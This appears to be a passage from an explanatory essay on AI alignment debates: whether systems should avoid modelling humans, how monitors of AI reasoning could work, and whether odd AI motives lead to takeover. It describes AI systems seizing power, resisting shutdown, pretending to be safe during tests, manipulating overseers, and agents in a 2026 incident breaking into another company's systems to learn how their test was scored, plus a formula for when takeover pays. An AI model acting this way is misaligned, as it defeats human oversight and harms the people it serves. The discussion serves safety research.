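Shah measures this information in bits, where each bit rules out half of the possibilities. If a user might want any of 1,024 things, a system needs ten bits to identify the right one. A general preference for small side effects might supply one bit, which leaves 512 possibilities. Shah objects to strict limits on side effects because they let this weak evidence settle what to do. He expects that a limit strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably also prevent the system from doing anything. In his view, such proposals appear to avoid human models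 only because they address safety and leave out usefulness.

*Thoughts on Human Models* raises part of this problem itself. Suppose a system that doesn't model people solves theorem proving, or learns to manufacture objects atom by atom. It isn't obvious how anyone would use these abilities to produce a good future, since the system knows nothing about what would make it good. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that copying some human ways of thinking may be the best way to make a system capable, and that people's preferences may be hard to separate from the rest of what it copies.

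Shah also objects that if one developer gives up human models and others don't, the others will have more useful systems, and these may be the dangerous ones. Avoiding human models would therefore help mainly if governments and companies coordinated very well, or if one careful developer got so far ahead that it could prevent others from building dangerous systems. Shah considers the second possibility unlikely, partly because the developer's system would have to help with this without being able to predict how people would react.

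In a conversation with Garrabrant in 2021, Shah also argued that avoiding human models could make systems harder to oversee. Developers can reward a system for its results alone, or also judge how it reached them. Judging the reasoning lets them correct a bad method before it causes harm, but it also teaches the system what its overseers consider good reasoning. A system that learned physics only from results would know less about people, but might reason in ways nobody understood.

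By then, Garrabrant had a different main reason for his proposal. He thought researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he was much less hopeful that they could tell whether it was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people might therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on only the harmful kind. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but agreed that it becomes harder when legitimate work resembles manipulation.

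The two also discussed what would happen as such systems became more capable. Shah thought a science system only somewhat smarter than people might well be safer without human models, because it couldn't plan a successful betrayal. He worried more about a far more capable one. If it had goals and sought more resources, it might quickly learn about people on its own, without having been taught to use that knowledge well. Garrabrant did not want to rely on systems without human models forever either, but he hoped they might provide technology that made a better solution possible.

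Their disagreement depends largely on how well researchers can inspect a system's reasoning. If researchers can tell help from manipulation, avoiding models of people gives up a lot for little benefit. Garrabrant's rule looks more attractive when they can't, but only for tasks that rarely require thinking about people. Shah agreed that developers should favour tasks such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing.

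### What remains after training on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that researchers might make advanced AI less likely to develop models of humans by default, but that has not happened. The leading general-purpose systems have already learned about people from pretraining on human text, and they would be far less capable without that pretraining.

The proposal still makes sense for tasks that don't need a general-purpose system. A laboratory that wants to predict protein shapes gains nothing from a program that also models people well enough to flatter them. If the laboratory does use a general-purpose system, it can at least check the results with methods that don't depend on persuading a person, such as a proof checker or a physical experiment. Developers can also keep descriptions of their tests and testers out of the training data, though a capable system may guess much of what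 is missing.

Garrabrant's idea of monitoring a system for thoughts about people is harder to apply to a language model, because a helpful model represents what its user will believe whenever it explains a result clearly. If researchers monitored a model for such representations while it worked on a physics problem, clear explanations could set off the alarm as well as misleading ones. To flag only the misleading ones, the monitor would have to tell the two apart, which Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

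Kumar and Garrabrant advised developers to model people either very well or not at all. For current systems, modeling people only in part seems more sensible than they suggested. A system with a general model of people but no information about a particular auditor has one less way to mislead her. The persuasion experiments suggest that this protection is limited, because a system can persuade someone without having much information about them.

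### Whether a safe system needs human-like motives

If advanced AI systems will know a great deal about people, their safety depends on what they do with that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems many strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to have children, though people went on to invent contraception. They expect at least one of so many drives to be open-ended, so that more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. A superintelligent system with such a drive would, they argue, take control of the world and use it for something worthless to us.

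Carlsmith thinks it is quite plausible that AI motives will be strange. He accepts that if a system pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal with enormous power, the result would probably have almost no value for people. But he wants to build systems that don't need such a goal. They would follow instructions and reject "rogue" options, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown.

This requires motives that concern the action itself more than its distant results. A person who refuses to lie does not tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week. Similarly, a system should follow an instruction to shut down even though it will then follow no more instructions. It may still work towards long-term results, but only because someone has instructed it to.

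Carlsmith argues that such motives can be somewhat inhuman and still be safe. He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. Suppose schmonesty requires every sentence to be true but permits misleading ones. An assistant that values schmonesty might tell the daughter that some patients live for years, without mentioning that her father almost certainly won't. That would be a serious failure, but schmonesty would not lead the assistant to take over the hospital. People also have slightly different ideas of honesty, and we often trust them anyway.

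He compares rejecting dangerous options to recognising cats. A program can recognise nearly all cats even if its idea of a cat is somewhat odd. If it instead had to produce the most cat-like image possible, that odd idea might lead it to produce something no person would call a cat. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for systems that maximise a goal, as the program does when it produces the image.

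Carlsmith calls an AI's motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any human has those motives. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would count as human-like if it meant by "paperclip" what we mean. Byrnes, by contrast, hopes to reproduce the human concern for others. Carlsmith thinks pretraining makes motives that are human-like in his sense more likely, but he doesn't think safety requires them.

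### How strong the rejection has to be

Even if a system has an open-ended drive, other motives may outweigh it. Carlsmith considers how much a system wants the power it could gain, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how averse it is to the methods it would have to use. In a simple version, the value of an attempt to take power is

p × gain − (1 − p) × cost of failure − aversion

where p is the chance of success and the gain is measured against continuing to obey. Suppose the gain is 10, the cost of failure is 20 and the aversion is 5. If p is 50%, the attempt is worth −10, and the system obeys. If p is 99%, it is worth 4.7, and the system tries to take power.

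Carlsmith's case is therefore stronger for systems that developers can still contain than for a superintelligence that could take over easily. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares often assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the system. For a system that could succeed 99% of the time, the aversion in this example would have to be above 9.7.

Making the aversion enormous would create other problems. A system that treated the smallest risk of dishonesty as unacceptable might refuse to answer most questions. A capable system may also find a harmful plan that its rules don't cover. For example, a system that refuses to lie might take power without lying. Human-like motives would not solve this problem because, as Carlsmith points out, it would also arise for an AI with ideal human scruples if that AI had a strong enough reason to take over and enough ways to do so.

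The two sides also disagree about how different dangerous situations will be from training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to face radically new situations constantly, because it will have so many more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could keep dangerous options away from a system while they make it more capable, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. This would make dangerous situations less different from training, but only if the system was not pretending to be safe during the tests. He is very worried that a system might pretend, and strange motives are one possible cause.

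Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that he had not yet seen an AI go rogue for a strange long-term goal. The misbehaviour he knew of mostly served recognisable goals, such as completing a task. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 fits this pattern, if METR was right that the agents' main goal was to understand how their test was scored. It also shows that an understandable goal does not make an AI safe, since the agents did not rule out breaking into another company's systems.

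A system that meets Carlsmith's requirement would still need an accurate model of humans. It has to know what people mean by their instructions in order to follow them, and what people will believe in order to avoid deceiving them. Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns about manipulation and unreliable checks would still apply to it. Carlsmith also says that relying on strange motives to restrain an AI smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. He hopes to use less capable systems, under tighter control, to find a way to avoid that situation.
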